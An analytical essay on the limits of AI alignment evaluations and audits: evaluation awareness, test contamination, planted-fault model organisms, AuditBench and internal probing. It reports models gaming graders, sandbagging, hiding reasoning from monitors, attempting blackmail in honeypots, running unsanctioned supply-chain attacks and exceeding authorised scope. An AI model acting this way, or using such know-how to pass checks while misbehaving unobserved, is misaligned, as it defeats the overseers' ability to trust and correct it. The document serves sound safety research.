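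This objection also partly applies to tests of agents. Outside companies connect models to scaffolds the developer has never seen, so a test with one scaffold is weaker evidence about an agent that uses another.

### Training a model not to scheme

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of whether training could stop models from acting covertly, for example by falsifying a log or hiding a failure. They used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it acts, then tested the trained models in scenarios like those in the table. The training substantially reduced covert behaviour, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite it as an example of how changing a model's reasoning can make the model safer.

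But the models had also become more likely to recognise a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on this and later work, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn reports that some of the alignment training at least doubled how often the model mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an evaluation. The rate of covert behaviour may therefore have fallen because the models were less inclined to act covertly, or because they had become better at recognising tests.

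To separate these explanations, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. They took runs in which a model had reasoned that it was in a test, deleted that reasoning and let the model continue. Covert behaviour went up. Then they took runs without any such reasoning and inserted passages about being tested that the model had written in other runs. Covert behaviour went down. So awareness of the test caused some of the good behaviour, and the measured rates made the models look better than they would have looked without it. (Experiments that suppress this awareness inside the model, rather than in its text, point the same way.)

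Awareness didn't explain all of the models' behaviour, since many runs came out the same after the edits. Hobbhahn suggests that the models may have had mixed motives, or that deleting the visible reasoning left some awareness in place. If the second explanation is right, the experiment understates how much the behaviour depended on awareness. Either way, a regulator can't use the experiment to work out the rate for a model that had no idea it was in a test.

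Schoen and Nitishinskaya traced much of this awareness to a stage of training that came before any safety training. They compared an early and a late version of a model from an experimental run that was part of o3's reinforcement learning. This stage taught the model skills and included no alignment scenarios, yet the share of alignment tests that the model identified as such rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share of capability tests that it called alignment tests stayed at zero, so the model had not started to call every test an alignment test.

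Other kinds of reasoning about grading increased more widely. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use *metagaming* to mean any reasoning about rewards or oversight that goes beyond what the scenario mentions, and this increased on capability tests too. The model reasoned about hidden tests that might run after it submitted its code, and searched its files for the script that would grade it. This habit helps a model that is rewarded for satisfying a grader, which may be why it appears without anyone intending it. Filtering the training data doesn't easily remove it. In the anti-scheming study, the researchers excluded examples that mentioned evaluation, but evaluation awareness still rose.

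These figures count only what the model wrote down. Hobbhahn asks how far we can trust the other 80% of runs when a model identifies the test in 20%. The released version of o3 makes the question harder to answer. In the log scenario, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs in the late experimental version to 2.7% in the released one, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The released model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or to leave its thoughts about the grader unwritten. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still looking for a way to tell which. In the sandbagging scenario, however, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

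More reasoning about oversight doesn't always go with better behaviour, possibly because a model can recognise an alignment test and still misjudge which behaviour scores well. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a model that should refuse a dangerous instruction in a test but concludes that it will score well by obeying.

### When a test makes a model look worse

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. For each of six models, they compared the success rate in the evaluation with the success rate in comparable decisions from real use, which they drew from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

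All six models did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points according to the news site Infobae. In their reasoning, the models also mentioned being in a test far more often during the evaluation (57.0% to 83.7% of cases) than in real use (4.6% to 23.5%).

These models behaved worse when they noticed they were being tested, contrary to the simple account of evaluation awareness, on which they should behave better. Hsu and Arnesen think the explanation may be what a model believes the test is for. According to Infobae, the models succeeded in 46.1% of test runs overall, in 61.3% when they worked out that the test was about respecting warnings, and in only 22.8% when they guessed the opposite aim, resisting malicious instructions.

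An agent may understandably mistake a genuine warning for a prompt injection, an instruction that attackers hide in a file or web page to hijack agents. Developers want agents to ignore such instructions, so an agent that makes this mistake will presumably carry on, and the evaluator will record a failure to respect warnings.

Those percentages alone don't prove that the guess affects the behaviour, because the runs in which models guessed correctly may have been easier. So Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct aim raised its success rate substantially, and telling it the wrong aim lowered the rate.

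This test's score therefore understates how well the models behave in use. A regulator might welcome an error in that direction, but the gap varies too much between models for a standard correction to work. Infobae also reports two caveats from Hsu and Arnesen, that the test cases only approximately match real ones and that six models are a small sample. Still, OpenAI notes in a post on its three approaches to measuring alignment that models with better scores on the test also tended to do better in use. The test may therefore help show whether a new model is worse than the old one, even though it can't supply the failure rate that a certificate would need.

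### Why models could still game the tests

The November study gives little evidence about scheming, because its scenarios involved everyday decisions about warnings, not a hidden goal that the model could protect by passing the test. A model with such a goal would also have reason to behave well in recorded coding sessions, so its behavior might not differ between the test and those sessions.

The study offers some support for the worry. Success depended heavily on whether the model guessed the aim of the test, and a model must guess that aim to game the test. If later models guess correctly more often, their scores will rise even if they are no more inclined to respect warnings. The gap that Hsu and Arnesen found could then shrink or reverse.

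Something like this may already have happened with another developer's models. peralice added one line at the start of a honeypot prompt to tell the model that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This seems to conflict with the finding that merely announcing an evaluation changes little, but the two results may be compatible because the added line also hints at the aim by mentioning behaviour. peralice describes the work as a couple of days' research and very tentative.

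Fable 5.2 also hardly cheated in most of the other honeypots, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. If that pattern holds, a low rate of cheating in honeypots could mainly mean that the model is good at recognising them.

A larger experiment points in the same direction. In *WARP*, Li, Chew and colleagues tested six leading models that operate a web browser, using attacks that hide malicious instructions in what the agent reads. On one benchmark, the models behaved more safely when told explicitly that they were being evaluated. This statement cut the attackers' success rate by 10.9 percentage points, while a neutral statement of the same length did not reduce it.

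Models may also underperform on purpose. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra quietly underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a current model is always trying its best. The underperformance doesn't establish a hidden goal, though, because a model might hold back out of reluctance to help with attacks.

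Awareness of being tested can raise or lower a model's score, so developers need to report its effect as well as how often it occurs. Anthropic judged that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no indication of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell whether to trust the model more or less than its scores suggest.

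### How an honest model can pass by mistake

A model can pass a test it ought to fail even if it doesn't recognise that it is being tested. Suppose the company with the invoice agent runs its honeypots and catches the agent changing payment addresses. The engineers add a rule about payment addresses to the agent's instructions and run the same honeypots again, and the agent passes. It may now be trustworthy with financial data in general, or it may only have learned to leave payment addresses alone. The second run can't show which, because the engineers used the first run to decide what to fix.

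Jackson and Khan, of the Vector Institute in Canada, call this test contamination. They regard changes such as swapping in a stronger model or adjusting the general instructions as fairly safe. Changes aimed at particular failures are dangerous, such as rewriting a prompt after inspecting the test cases or copying failed cases into it as worked examples. The test then measures memory instead of how well the good behaviour generalises.

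A developer can contaminate a test without changing a model, by using the results to choose which version to release. Suppose it trains twenty versions that each misbehave in 2% of runs, and tests each version 100 times. Any one version has about a 13% chance of a clean record (0.98^100), but the chance that at least one of the twenty has one is about 94%. If the developer releases that version, it can truthfully report 100 clean runs for a model that is no better than the other nineteen.

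The usual protection is a *held-out test*, which nobody uses to train, adjust or select the model. In this example, a fresh set of 100 runs would expose the chosen version about 87% of the time. The new test also has to differ in substance from the old one. An agent that has learned from two hundred variations on the payment-address honeypot will probably pass the next variation, so a different temptation, such as a customer's password left in a shared file, would be a better test. Once engineers change the model in response to the result, the test is no longer held out, and they need another.

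An outsider usually can't tell which tests a developer has already used in this way. In 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that companies do much of the work on alignment evaluations internally and publish it late or not at all. A regulator could avoid the problem by having an independent body write the held-out tests and keep them secret until the model is final.

Improving a model on known failures can still help. OpenAI found that when it built tests from real incidents with a long-running agent and improved the agent's results on them, the agent also behaved more safely in later use. Real use served as the held-out test, and it is the most important check. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that if developers turn every misdeed they catch into a test and train against it, they may keep selecting for models that misbehave only where nobody will catch them. A held-out test gives little protection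 against this if the model also recognises it as a test.

Training can also produce a fault that ordinary tests miss, even when no one has tuned the model to pass them. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts an experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst automatically graded tasks they could find. Many such tasks are faulty or impossible, so they mainly reward cheating. The model cheated readily on graded tasks but did no worse than the normal model on alignment tests that had nothing to do with hacking or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and put a grader in plain view, they could get it to do what it had previously refused to do.

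Evaluators often try to remove signs of grading to make a test more realistic. In this model, those signs brought out the fault, so a more realistic test might have missed it.

Some tests are also too easy. Li and colleagues wrote 50 harder and more realistic tasks for the browser agents. Attacks on six models succeeded 80.7% of the time on these tasks, compared with 22.3% and 27.0% on two existing benchmarks. A developer who relied on the older benchmarks would have thought the agents much safer than they were under a better attack.

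### Why a failure tells evaluators more than a pass

Fewer of these doubts apply to a failed test. In the earlier example, the test has a detection rate of 20% and 5% of models have a fault. If sound models fail the test 5% of the time, a pass lowers the probability of a fault only from 5% to about 4.2%, while a failure raises it to about 17%. If sound models never failed, a single failure would prove that the model had a fault. A failure also leaves a record of what the model did, which evaluators can study and follow up with further tests.

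The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes one of the clearest recent failures. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute gave the model a cybersecurity exercise to see whether it would attack targets outside the exercise. Another language model simulated everything, so the attacks could do no real damage. The institute also switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

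Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, planting malicious code in software that other people would install. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, Astra invented identities, sent harmless contributions to a software project to win trust, and posted supportive comments from other fake accounts until the simulated reviewer accepted the malicious code.

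OpenAI's own tests had produced more favourable results. In the system card published with Astra, OpenAI described the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Both findings could be correct, since Astra may behave better than its predecessor in ordinary work but worse when it is stuck in a cybersecurity exercise, much as o3's rate of misbehaviour depended on the scenario. But a certificate based only on the developer's tests would have missed the attacks.

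The institute named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results. Astra may have noticed that the environment was artificial and decided that an attack would hurt nobody, in which case the 29.2% overstates how often it would attack in reality. The institute still considered it possible that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation, partly because AI agents had attacked real systems during earlier tests.

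The failure also doesn't show that Astra was scheming. The model often asked for permission before it attacked, which a careful schemer would be unlikely to do. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Help Net Security reports that the institute then revised the instructions to explicitly limit the exercise to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack, which suggests that unclear instructions were not the whole problem.

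OpenAI acted on a similar failure before those questions were settled. In September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters) reported that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Punto Informatico also links the decision to the kind of behaviour that the institute had found in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could conclude that the model wasn't ready without knowing how often or why it would overstep in real use, but to justify a release based on a clean result, it would have needed to know how often the tests catch such behaviour when it is present.

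OpenAI's system cards for a later model, GPT-6.2, describe tests of whether agents bypass explicit refusals or attack systems outside their assigned task. These tests look for a fault developers already know about. The AI Security Institute likewise used earlier incidents to decide what to test for in Astra. It says that how to find failures no previous model has shown is an urgent and open technical question.

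## Audits of models with deliberately planted faults

When an alignment audit of a real model finds no faults, the auditors can't tell how many they missed, because nobody has a full list of the model's faults. Researchers get around this by training a *model organism*, a model with a deliberately planted fault, and giving it to auditors who don't know what the fault is. The researchers can then check whether the auditors found it. This is the only direct way to measure a detection rate, which determines how much a clean audit should change anyone's mind.

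### How Anthropic planted a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a study by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues that Anthropic published in 2025, gives the fullest account of such an exercise. Developers train chatbots partly on scores from a *reward model*, a second AI model that imitates human judgements of quality. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot that knew about the mistakes could exploit them. Marks and colleagues wanted to plant this fault in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, so that it would do whatever it believed reward models scored highly, even when it knew that users wouldn't want that.

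The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish. A language model then wrote fake articles, memos and chat logs that presented these errors as real research findings, and the researchers trained Claude on these documents. This taught Claude about the errors but did not yet make it exploit them habitually, so the researchers then trained it to exploit 47 of the 52.

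The researchers held back the other five errors to check that the model had a hidden objective for an auditor to find, and had not merely picked up 47 odd habits. The model exploited those five as well, although its training had never rewarded it for doing so. It also exploited new errors that it first read about in a news article during a conversation. It did this more than it catered to the tastes of other judges, such as academic reviewers, when the article described those instead.

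The model sometimes admitted its objective when asked to explain itself, which would have made the audit too easy. The researchers therefore taught it that reward models penalize such admissions, and trained it to resist questioning designed to extract them.

### Four teams and one fault

Four teams who knew nothing about this training then audited the model, starting with an open-ended search. The organisers planned to then point out one odd behaviour, a habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and ask what caused it. To succeed, a team had to trace this habit to known errors in reward models and identify more than 90% of the 52 errors.

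| Team | Access | Route to the answer | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | Examined the model's internal features | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | Catalogued odd behaviours, then examined internal features | 31 |
| 3 | Model weights and training data, but no tools for reading internal features | Coaxed hints out of the model and searched the data | 10 |
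| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find the objective | More than 70 |

All three successful teams found the fake documents, which made up 0.01% of the main training dataset the organisers had given them. They could then read the list of errors in the documents or ask the model to recite it. Team 3 had got the model to mention reward models and a fictional Oxford study, and was about to search the data for those terms when it found the documents by searching for a made-up person's name. The language model that wrote the documents had happened to use that name repeatedly, which real auditors can't count on.

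Team 4, made up of researchers from outside Anthropic, identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It never found their cause, although it came close at times. For example, the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). But without the training data, the team couldn't rule out that somebody had trained each behaviour into the model directly.

This matters for certification because outside auditors often have no more access than Team 4 had. Marks and colleagues think the task was possible through conversation alone, since that is how Team 3 got its hints, but Team 3 also had data to search afterwards. In its summary for general readers, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic calls access to the training data crucial but advises against drawing strong conclusions from a comparison of four teams.

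The score of three in four also warrants caution because two of the four teams were originally one. The organisers had planned only one team with tools for reading internal features. One member, working from New York, found the documents in 90 minutes, before most of the California-based team had woken up, so the organisers split the team in two to let the others carry on. All four teams also examined the same model, so their results show how auditors fared against one fault, not what share of faults an audit would find.

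### Which techniques worked on that model

Afterwards, Marks and colleagues compared eight techniques on the same model. They already knew what the planted fault was, so some of the successes depended on queries that a blind auditor might not have thought of.

| Technique | What the auditor does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Searches the training data for chosen words | Worked for a few terms, but probably not enough alone |
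| Semantic search | Ranks training documents by how close they are in meaning to a query | Often found the fake documents |
| Prefilling | Writes the opening words of the model's answer | One opening led the model to mention reward models or related training in 11% of answers |
| Other personas | Makes the model write the user's lines, or continue plain text | Drew out key information in 1.2% of samples for the user's lines and 11.4% for plain text |
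| Active features | Looks at which internal features respond to a prompt | Found a feature linked to reward-model errors |
| Causal features | Looks for features that alter a behaviour when the auditor turns them up or down | Found such features, but with settings that may not suit other models |
| Assistant features | Looks at features that are active whenever the model is about to answer | Two of 83 such features concerned reward-model errors |
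| Added noise | Disturbs the model's internal activity at random | Exposed the secret in under 1% of answers |

Team 1 won quickly with a tool that reads the model's internal features, but a semantic search tool, which never looks inside the audited model, also found the fake documents when the researchers gave it Team 1's prompt. The win was therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that reading features can extract knowledge a model is hiding. Reading features did have an advantage when the auditor started from an example of bad behaviour. When the example was the model adding chocolate to an omelette, semantic search returned other recipes, while the internal features pointed to reward-model errors. Marks and colleagues concluded that such tools could add value in principle, but that showing this in practice would take more blind trials.

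### Fifty-six faulty models and an automated auditor

To measure how detection varies between faults, researchers need many faults and an auditor who can start afresh each time. Human auditors can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 faulty models and used an AI agent as the auditor.

The 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. In one behaviour, the model subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests when it discusses policy. In another, it gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers. The researchers planted each behaviour in some models with example conversations that displayed it, and in others with documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker method for some and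 a stronger one for others. There is one model for each combination of behaviour, planting method and secrecy training.

The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set. Each run ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if another language model judged any of them to be right.

| Tools available to the agent | Runs that identified the behaviour |
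|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus continuing plain text, with a helper model to write varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus making the model write the user's lines, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus prefilling, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus any one of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat, plus conversations recorded by Petri, an existing auditing tool | 30.9% |
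| Chat, plus adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper mattered largely because the agent used the techniques poorly by itself. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation without a helper, the agent never tried it. Some tools made the results worse. Pushing models towards honesty often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. Petri's recordings helped the agent find models that give in to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) but distracted it from models that withhold information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60).

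Five tools for looking inside the model raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker secrecy training. On models with the stronger secrecy training, the tools did slightly worse on average than chat alone.

The method of planting the fault affected the agent's success rate about as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned the fault from example conversations and had the stronger secrecy training. On the hardest group, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who tested its tools only on the easiest group would greatly overestimate how well they work.

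These success rates also differ from the detection rate a regulator needs, because every model in the benchmark had a planted fault and the agent was told to look for one. The agent would presumably have made ten guesses about a sound model too. Sheshadri and colleagues note that checking a suspicion is easier than coming up with one, so the ten guesses may still be useful if people follow them up. But a certificate would also require a false-alarm rate, which the benchmark's headline figures don't include.

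### A fault that Anthropic's audit missed

By April 2026, Anthropic had run four exercises with model organisms to test the auditing methods it uses in practice. It reports that auditing succeeded in all the earlier ones, including the study of hidden objectives. According to a footnote, an automated audit in one study identified seven of ten models that had been instructed to behave oddly. In another, it rated four subtly misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4 as worse than the models they came from, and a brief manual review found highly concerning deception in all four. In a third, a person working with an automated agent identified three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic had trained to undermine the company, and correctly judged two others to be sound.

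In the latest exercise, Anthropic trained a model to put bugs and flaws into code, but only after the model had worked through several separate contexts that shared an external memory. The model did nothing harmful within any single fresh conversation. Anthropic chose this behaviour because it would be hard for an audit to find, but did not train the model to conceal it or to avoid mentioning it elsewhere. The audit did not detect the fault.

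Anthropic considers the miss consistent with its earlier claim that an audit may overlook behaviour that occurs rarely or never in the situations it covers. Its monitoring of models in use did detect the harmful behaviour, and its tools for checking training data flagged the data that had produced it. The company also argues that a similar fault in Mythos Preview would do no harm at present, because Anthropic's own use of the model doesn't create the conditions that trigger it.

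That last argument holds only while the model is used in the same way. Anthropic concedes that a new tool or a change in the surrounding software could trigger the behaviour, and it considers the triggering conditions plausible in real use. A certificate based on this audit would have to list the memory tools the model may use, and would lapse when the developer added another.

The blogger thezvi draws a harsher lesson in *Claude Mythos*. The post takes the exercise as confirmation that fairly simple strategies would get a misaligned model through all of Anthropic's evaluations, if the model could arrive at one during training without anyone noticing. Anthropic's tools did detect the training data in this case, but those data existed because somebody had written them to teach the strategy. A model that developed the strategy on its own might leave no such data to find. Even so, thezvi was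 confident that Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview correctly.

### What four exercises can prove

Suppose an audit finds each fault with the same probability *d*, and the exercises are independent. The chance of four detections in four exercises is d⁴, which falls to 5% when *d* is about 47%. Four successes out of four would therefore put the 95% lower bound on the detection rate at 47%. With one miss, the relevant figure is the chance of at least three detections in four:

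4d³(1 − d) + d⁴

This equals 5% when *d* is about 25%, so the record after the latest exercise is compatible with an audit that misses anywhere from hardly any faults to three in four.

If a model had a 5% chance of a hidden fault before the audit, a clean result lowers that chance to 2.7% when the audit detects 47% of such faults and to 3.8% when it detects 25%, assuming no false alarms. Both figures would be too high for a regulator who required a chance of 0.1% or less.

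The bound also depends on which exercises are included and which count as successes. Anthropic refers to four exercises including the latest, but its footnote describes four earlier studies. Anthropic also counts one study as a success even though it missed three of ten models.

| What one counts | Detections | 95% lower bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises, by Anthropic's count | 3 of 4 | 25% |
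| Studies in the footnote, plus the latest exercise | 4 of 5 | 34% |
| Individual faulty models in all of these | 15 of 19 | 58% |

Even the count by model, which looks best of the three figures, treats models from one study as independent although they share a base model, a training method and a set of auditors. It also combines results from human and automated investigators, and includes faults whether or not the researchers tried hard to hide them. None of the three figures can be used as the detection rate for Anthropic's audit of Mythos Preview.

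More exercises would narrow the range slowly. To show with 95% confidence that an audit detects at least 90% of faults, a developer would need 29 detections in a row, or 46 exercises with at most one miss. To show a detection rate of at least 98%, which would reduce a 5% risk to 0.1%, it would need 149 detections in a row.

Good model organisms take a long time to build. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, estimates that the one with the hidden objective took eight to twelve months of one person's full-time work, and guesses that he could make another of similar quality in one and a half to three months. At that pace, 149 of them would take one person between 19 and 37 years.

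AuditBench shows that an automated process lets researchers produce faulty models with much less effort. Its 896 runs per set of tools are enough to estimate the average for its 56 models to within a few percentage points. But those models cover only 14 behaviours, all planted by similar methods in one base model, and more runs on them would not show how the agent performs on other behaviours.

### Whether the results carry over to natural faults

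All these calculations assume that the planted faults resemble those that arise by accident in ordinary training. They could differ in ways that make an audit look better or worse than it is.

Planted faults are easier to find in some respects. In the hidden-objectives study, a few documents in the training data described the model's fault, and all three successes depended on them. Marks and colleagues expect a real objective to arise from many influences that no document states. Sheshadri and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own models, since earlier research found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity. A fault with more diffuse origins may not produce such a readable change.

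Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos 5 supports this. After its models attacked outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched the training of Mythos 5 for the source of the biased reasoning the model had shown. It could not identify a single root cause, so an auditor who had learned from the 2025 game to look for an incriminating document would have found nothing.

In other respects, planted faults are harder to find than natural ones. Many AuditBench models readily disclosed their faults when asked, until the researchers trained them not to. Natural faults don't come with secrecy training, and a model that cuts corners in its code may do so in plain view. The developers of a model organism can also study the audit and choose a fault to evade it, as Anthropic did in its latest exercise, whereas natural faults arise by accident. The auditors in these studies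 also often worked under tighter limits than a developer would before a release. AuditBench used a small model with a fixed limit on text, and Anthropic's manual review of its Sonnet 4 variants was much shorter than a real investigation.

These considerations apply to different faults, so they don't cancel out. Anthropic distinguishes *coherent misalignment*, an unintended goal that shapes most of what a model does even where it doesn't show, from *context-dependent misalignment*, harmful behaviour that appears only in some situations, perhaps rare ones. It expects audits to find the coherent kind more easily, since almost any conversation gives the auditor another chance to catch it. For the context-dependent kind, it relies more on trial use within the company and on monitoring. The fault in the latest exercise was context-dependent, so the miss is weaker evidence that the audit would fail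 to catch a model that schemes everywhere.

Anthropic acknowledges, though, that a coherent schemer has its own advantage. Its misalignment probably surfaced during training, where overseers would have penalised any open sign of it, so if the goal survived, it probably did so in a careful and covert form. Misalignment can also be both context-dependent and strategic. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the rare context might be one in which the model is confident that nobody is testing it, or has a great deal to gain.

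Audits can also miss natural faults, not only those designed to evade them. Anthropic admits that its auditing of Mythos 5 before release did not warn it of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. Nobody can calculate a miss rate from this case, because nobody knows how many other natural faults the audits caught or missed.

### Can auditing become a measurable science?

Marks thinks measurements like these could give alignment researchers a number to improve. Researchers who design faster algorithms already have one, so they can tell whether they are succeeding, while alignment researchers mostly argue or defer to a few prominent people. He proposes that auditing researchers try to build tools that raise an auditing agent's success rate on a standard set of faulty models. For example, a technique for comparing two versions of a model would count as progress if it helped the agent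 discover what had gone wrong between them.

He concedes that the test sets weren't ready for this in 2025. There was only one good model organism for open-ended audits, so researchers had to tune their agent on the same model they tested it on. AuditBench has since eased that problem, because its tools could be developed on 12 of its 56 models. Anthropic has also released an open-source replication of the original.

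The researcher Richard Ngo objected to the whole approach in a comment on the essay. He argues that great advances come from new ways of understanding a subject, which nobody can score in advance, and that a bad metric is worse than none because it misleads people. He wants junior researchers to understand misalignment better than anyone else, and fears that they will instead optimise someone else's proxy. Marks agrees about bad metrics but thinks this one can be made good. He adds that solving a problem nobody else can solve is one of the best ways to show that an insight is real.

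I think Ngo's worry is weaker for certification than for research. A regulator needs the detection rate to be accurate, even if it inspires no new theories. However good our understanding, a regulator wouldn't know how often an audit fails unless somebody counted the failures.

Fabien Roger, a co-author of the hidden-objectives study, made a more practical criticism. He expects a given technique to find a given fault almost always or almost never, so he thinks an average across faults is not very informative and most of the value is in building faults that existing methods cannot find. AuditBench's results partly support his expectation. For one group of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the agent identified the fault in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 15 of 16 with two of the assisted techniques. But with a tool for reading internal features, it did so in 8 of 16, which does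 not fit the pattern he expects.

If Roger is broadly right, an average detection rate of 50% might mean that the method cannot detect half of all faults, so repeating the audit would not find them. A certificate would need to include a detection rate for each kind of fault, and the regulator would still have to guess which kinds the model was likely to have.

Ryan Greenblatt broadly welcomed the proposal, but his main concern was that methods might not transfer. Questioning works well on current models because they are bad at keeping secrets, but he doesn't expect it to work on the systems that worry him most. Marks shares some of this concern, and warns that if all the evidence comes from model organisms, researchers may develop methods that work only on them.

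As a remedy, he suggests testing auditors on released models whose faults have since come to light. One test would be whether an auditing agent could have discovered that Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on coding tasks, or that one version of GPT-4o flattered its users so much that OpenAI withdrew it. Mythos 5 would now make another test case. Such a collection would remove the doubt about artificial faults, but it would leave out any fault that nobody had noticed, including those a model had successfully hidden.

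## Evidence from inside the model

A model that hides a fault from auditors has to work out, somewhere in its computation, that there is something to hide. Evidence from that computation, rather than from the model's outputs, is called *white-box evidence*. It is the main reply to the objection that a capable model can fake good behaviour. Training shapes what a model writes and does, but it gives the model no practice at fooling internal measurements if developers keep those measurements out of training. Hubinger hoped for evaluations based on understanding a model's internal computation. The reply works only if the measurements detect the model's reasoning about what to hide, and a safety certificate would also need to include how often they miss it.

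### How researchers find a concept and suppress it

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. The model keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer updates that list. Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with many dimensions. Certain directions in this space correspond to concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or being in an evaluation, and a concept is more active when the point lies further along its direction.

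Researchers can find a direction by training a *probe*, a small classifier that learns to tell examples with the concept from examples without it. A probe finds only concepts that researchers thought to look for, and it may detect information that the model holds but doesn't use. Another method, dictionary learning, splits the model's activity into many features without needing a list of concepts, but researchers must then work out what each feature means.

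Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce a method called the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words a model's internal state makes it more likely to say, either now or later. If researchers nudge the numbers at layer ℓ, the numbers at the final layer shift in response. The Jacobian is the table of those shifts, and the lens averages it over many positions in a thousand texts:

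J_ℓ = average of (change in final layer ÷ change in layer ℓ)

The lens multiplies the internal state by J_ℓ, then applies the model's own procedure for turning its final layer into words, to produce a ranked list of words. J_ℓ is averaged over many texts because a single text would mix the model's general readiness to mention a concept with how it was using that concept at the time. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, it wrote only the numbers, but the lens also showed "halfway" and "done".

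Researchers suppress a concept by removing the part of the model's internal state that lies along the concept's direction and letting the model continue. If the model then behaves differently, the concept was probably contributing to its behaviour, which a probe alone cannot show.

### What models do when they stop noticing the test

Gurnee and colleagues used suppression on Sonnet 4.5 in a honeypot about blackmail. The model works as an assistant with access to a company's email. The emails reveal that an executive who intends to shut the assistant down that day is having an affair. As the model read them, the lens showed "leverage" and "scandal", then "threat" and "survival". The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had noticed the scenario was staged.

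The researchers suppressed 28 tokens of that sort. The share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test in its written reasoning fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13 in 180, or about 7%. By the usual calculation, 180 runs without blackmail give a 95% upper bound of about 1.7% on the blackmail rate. An evaluator who had only the ordinary runs would therefore have been confident that the rate was below 1.7%, which is less than a quarter of the rate observed when the model rarely mentioned a test.

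In most of the altered runs the model still refused and gave ethical reasons, so its good behaviour did not depend entirely on recognising the test. The 7% may not be the rate in a real office, because some of the change could come from impaired reasoning. The suppressed tokens included "experiment" and fragments of "hypothetical" and "false", which a model might need for ordinary judgement.

Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran a similar check called *realism steering*. The company suppressed the model's internal representations related to being tested and measured the effect on the results of its automated audits. Some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful operator instructions. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited.

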